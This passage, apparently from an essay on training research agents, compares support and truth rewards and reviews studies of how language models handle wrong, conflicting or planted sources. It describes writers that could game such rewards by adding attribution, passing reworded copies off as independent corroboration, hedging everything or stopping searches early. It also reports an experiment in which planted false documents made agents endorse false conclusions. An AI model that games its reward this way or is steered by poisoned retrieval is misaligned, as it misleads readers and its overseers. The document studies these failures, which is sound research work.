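The writer could instead put "According to a local history site" before the first sentence. The new sentence is true, because the site does give that date. Support checks, like the AIS standard before them, in effect verify this attributed version even when the writer states the claim without attribution.

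| Wording | Support check | Check against fresh evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "The parkway changed hands in 1972." | 1 | 0 |
| "According to a local history site, the parkway changed hands in 1972." | 1 | 1 if the judge keeps the attribution, 0 if it drops it |
| "A local history site gives 1972, but provincial records give 1970." | 1 if the judge reads both pages | 1 |

Attribution shows the reader that the date comes from one website, but a support check gives no extra credit for it. Claim extraction can also remove the attribution, which leaves the first two sentences identical. Under a truth check, a writer could easily avoid penalties by adding "according to" to anything doubtful.

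In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a judge whether a report endorses a false conclusion as its own. Quoting, mentioning or refuting the conclusion doesn't count. This works for one known falsehood, but computing a reward would require making the same distinction for every claim.

Splitting a report into claims can also make balanced writing look one-sided. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) compares each claim with each source document and counts the claims that some documents support and others contradict. A sentence such as "A reports X; B reports Y" may become two claims, each taking one side. The researchers suspect this is why detailed instructions to attribute claims didn't reliably improve scores.

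### Separate rewards or credulous writers

One position is that developers should reward faithfulness and truth separately. Anyone can check a sentence against a page, but even the specialists in *DeepFact* often misjudged whether a claim was true. Separate scores also show what went wrong. If an agent accurately copies a false date, a single low score could teach it to ignore the pages it fetches and write from memory, which would often be worse.

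Critics reply that a reward for support alone trains writers to trust their sources too readily. As in the food supplement example, a rollout that copies the history site's date gets the same reward as one that searches further and corrects the date from provincial records. A third rollout that doubts the date without finding a source scores lower than both, so GRPO makes the model less likely to express such doubt.

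I think the critics are right about the incentive, but scoring support and truth separately would answer their objection if developers trained on both scores. If only support is rewarded, measuring truth doesn't change what the writer learns. We don't know how much more credulous training on support would make models, because the experiments below don't compare models before and after such training.

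### How models handle wrong and conflicting pages

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether a model would give up a correct answer when a document contradicted it. The study took 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and sports records, and altered the answers in the accompanying documents. GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer in 60.8% of the cases where it had been right without the document, and Claude Opus did so in 31.3%.

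Extreme errors were less persuasive. When a document raised the maximum daily dose of olanzapine from 30 to 45 milligrams, GPT-4o repeated the wrong figure, but it ignored the figure when the document gave 300.

Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024), in *WikiContradict*, gave models two Wikipedia passages that contradicted each other. A fully correct answer had to report both versions and the conflict between them. In a human evaluation of 48 questions, the best model did this 10.4% of the time, or 43.8% when the prompt warned it about contradictions. With the warning, it succeeded on 60.0% of explicit conflicts but only 17.6% of those that required inference. In one conflict that required inference, one passage gave the number of *Lusitania* survivors and the other gave only the numbers aboard and killed.

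These models are old, but the studies show why one instruction to "mention conflicts" isn't enough. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, had experts label the search results for 458 questions and defined a suitable response for each kind of disagreement:

| Relation between sources | Example question | Suitable response | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly | 161 |
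| Complementary answers | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Present the sides neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Prefer the latest figure | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Disregard the false source | 5 |

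The researchers chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so the counts don't show how common each kind is on the web. Even so, plain misinformation was rare among the top search results, while old figures and real disputes were much easier to find.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, supported 96.2% of its factual sentences with its sources, but it suitably handled only 36.2% of the questions with conflicting opinions. It often gave only one side or strongly favoured it. A support check can also approve a false statement. Another answer in the study dated the premiere of the *Prison Break* season to 4 April 2017 and its release to 30 May, citing a page for each. The second page was wrong, and the answer tried to reconcile the two dates instead of choosing between them.

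Newer models still have this problem. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B conflicting passages and asked for short reports. In each setting, the passages both supported and contradicted between 50% and 56% of the claims. Telling the models to hedge and acknowledge disagreements changed this share by less than two percentage points. FActScore would accept all these claims, because it checks only whether the evidence as a whole contains support.

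Research agents may be more vulnerable than these short tests suggest. Zhu, Li and colleagues wrote documents supporting false conclusions on 100 research tasks and added them to what the agents could retrieve. Adding one such document raised the average share of reports endorsing the false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. Its position in the search results hardly mattered, and adding more false documents had little further effect.

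Every document in the test had first failed a fact-check by five models with search, including the three that powered the open agents. The same models could therefore recognise the falsehood when asked to check it, but often accepted it while researching a report. Telling the agents to verify their evidence and having a second agent check the finished report each reduced the problem but did not remove it.

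*DRNOISE* (2026) shows how a support check can favour the wrong answer. An agent must work out the answer to each of its 100 questions from several records. One asks which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. No true document states the answer directly, but in the second half of the test, one false summary names the wrong supplier.

| Model | Correct without the false summary | Correct with it |
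|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

The agents had often retrieved true records before giving the false answer. A verifier that checks one page at a time would make this worse, because a page directly supports the false answer and no page states the true one. The legal reward's second pass, which credits conclusions that follow from verified claims, could credit the true answer, but the false answer would still get full marks.

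The test is deliberately harder than real research, where sources often state the truth directly. Its results suggest that agents tend to choose a ready-made answer over one they must piece together, but they don't measure how often agents are wrong in practice.

### Rewarding independent evidence

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt to reward the handling of several sources, in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*. Their judge reads the question, all the retrieved pages and the answer, then works through six layers. It stops at the first failure and labels the answer with that layer's number.

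| Layer | Question |
|---|---|
| 1 | Does the main claim cite a real page on the right subject? |
| 2 | Do at least two cited sources support it? |
| 3 | Does that support come from at least two independent origins? |
| 4 | Does the answer recognise any conflict among the retrieved sources? |
| 5, if the sources agree | Does the answer keep their scope and qualifications? |
| 5, if they conflict | Does it state which source takes which position? |
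| 6, only if they conflict | Does it weigh their authority, dates and consistency soundly, or explain why the evidence can't settle the matter? |

An answer that passes every layer it reaches gets a 7. If the sources agree, that means passing the first five layers.

The third layer checks for false corroboration, in which several links appear to confirm a claim but all repeat one source. Three news sites that reprint the same press release count as one source, while two reporters who each interviewed witnesses count as two, even if they cover the same event.

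Zhao and colleagues applied the tree to 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, that had all passed a check of the final answer. In 85 (33.2%), several web addresses traced back to too few independent origins. Another 23 had no valid citation for the main claim, and four relied on one source. Of the 54 answers that reached the fourth layer with conflicting sources, 32 ignored the conflict and only five passed every later test. The answers are mostly Chinese and come from one service, so rates may differ for other agents.

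Natural answers rarely reached the deeper layers, which left too few examples to train a judge. So the researchers rewrote answers to real questions and added documents where an example needed a conflict or an independent source. Frontier models checked the labels, and human experts chose the 1,160 examples for the final test.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model on separate examples, first by imitating a larger model's judgments and then with GRPO. It gave the exact label in 83.9% of cases, up from 38.3% before training. It was weakest at checking whether a conclusion was overstated or understated when sources agree. That is a serious weakness for report writing, because research agents often overstate their conclusions.

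### What the training test changed

Zhao and colleagues then used this model to train Qwen3-8B. They froze the search and its results, so the writer could change only the answer. The reward was:

reward = (label − 1) ÷ 6

Training did not reward truth. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the trained model's answers to 512 questions from before training and after 200 steps. The average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers labeled 5 to 7 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

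Much of this gain may come from learning to cite at all. The number of answers that failed the first layer fell from 186 to 20, while the average label among the other answers rose only from 3.88 to 4.32. If the newly cited answers had averaged the original 3.88, the overall average would have risen to 3.77, which would account for about two-thirds of the improvement. The remaining third suggests that the writer also learned to use its sources better, at least by Gemini's judgment.

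The frozen search also limits the score an honest writer can get. If all the support in the retrieved pages comes from one origin, no truthful answer can score above 3. A higher score means that the judge made a mistake or the writer learned to present copies as independent evidence. Zhao and colleagues propose grouping questions by this "honest ceiling" and looking for answers above it, but they report no results for the check, so it remains unclear how much of the gain, if any, came from false corroboration.

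The order of the layers also means that an answer relying on one official record may stop at the second layer and earn 0.17, even if that record is the best possible source. An answer that cites two independent sources but ignores a third that contradicts them gets a 4 and earns 0.5. The tree also can't establish that a claim is true, since independent sources can both be wrong. Zhao and colleagues accept this limit and recommend using their reward alongside a check of the final answer.

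### What QUEST means by "trusted"

An agent can also record doubts while it researches. When the working text of QUEST, the agent by Xie and colleagues, grows too long, GPT-5-mini condenses it into a "Context State" with three lists:

- **Trusted:** claims that a visited page states clearly.
- **Untrusted:** claims that visited sources contradict or that are clearly unreliable, with the reason.
- **Uncertain:** claims with partial or conflicting evidence, with the next page to visit or search to run.

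The agent continues from this summary. Its instructions tell it to use trusted claims without searching again and to follow up uncertain ones.

A "trusted" claim is therefore one that the agent has found support for, and it may still be false. If QUEST had read only the history site, it could have added 1972 to the trusted list, perhaps with the note "no further search needed", which the instructions allow. The agent would then be less likely to find the provincial records. Each entry has a claim, sources and a reason, but no separate field for a date, so the agent could also record the 2014 traffic count without its year.

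The lists are still useful because they preserve disagreements that an ordinary summary might omit, but QUEST's reward doesn't use them. A developer could lower the score when a report states an uncertain or untrusted claim without qualification. That would reward the agent for listing fewer claims, so a separate model would have to maintain the lists.

### Four additions to a support reward

Developers could reward other properties of the evidence alongside support. Each would address a different part of the parkway example, and a writer could easily satisfy each one.

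| Reward | Problem it could catch | Easy way to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Source quality | The date from a weak website | Cite pages that look official |
| Dates | The old traffic count | Add "in 2014" and stop searching |
| Disclosure of conflict | The one-sided speed-limit claim | Hedge everything, or avoid finding the other study |
| Independent support | The date that only one site gives | Cite sites that reword one source |

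**Source quality.** *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026) trains a model to choose which search agents to use, and the model's reward includes a credibility score from an LLM judge. A report writer's reward could include a similar score, but there is little evidence that it would help. When Liu, Halfaker and colleagues had a model assess the trustworthiness of documents before revising its answers, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%. A document's appearance can also mislead the judge. In the tests by Zhu, Li and colleagues, how often models adopted false conclusions varied with the apparent authority and style of the documents.

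A program can compare a page's date with the period a claim describes, and a judge can look for newer figures in the log. But the log may hold an old copy of the page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested AI search services on 90 public pages and classed 20 of Anthropic's answers as out of date, compared with three misses in a control. The gap was much smaller for OpenAI and Google, and the test probably missed many outdated answers.

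A date reward should also avoid penalising a writer for changes that happen after it fetches the page. *ChurnBench* (2026), a test with changing business data, records every change and can therefore separate answers that were right when the agent retrieved the facts from those that were never right. The open web has no such record, so a developer would need dated copies of the pages.

Telling models which of their claims have conflicting evidence can make their answers more accurate. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues gave models this feedback and let them answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score on TruthfulQA rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, while a general instruction to consider the evidence raised it to 86.8%. The feedback sometimes made answers worse. For example, one model changed a correct answer about chewing gum in Singapore after several authoritative-looking pages wrongly stated that chewing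 it was illegal.

Rewarding writers for disclosing conflicts between sources could also produce false balance. When Cattan and colleagues had Gemini identify the type of conflict before answering, the share of suitable responses rose from 36.2% to 73.3% on questions with conflicting opinions, but fell from 78.4% to 74.7% on questions without a conflict. The reward would need to penalise writers for inventing disputes as well as for hiding them.

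If a second, independent source were required, the writer would have to look beyond the history site and might find the provincial records. But some facts have only one good source, such as a court's judgment or a company's accounts. A developer could exempt these primary sources and require independent support only for disputed or surprising claims.

To find conflicts, the judge also has to read more than the cited pages. With 150 claims and 40 pages, as in the earlier budget, comparing every claim with every page takes 6,000 comparisons instead of 225. Checking only the main conclusions would take fewer, but an agent could still avoid disclosing a conflict by ending its search before it found one. To address this, the judge could pool the pages from all the rollouts in a GRPO group. If one agent found the second speed-limit study, the judge could use it to check every report in the group,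 including those by agents that stopped searching too soon.
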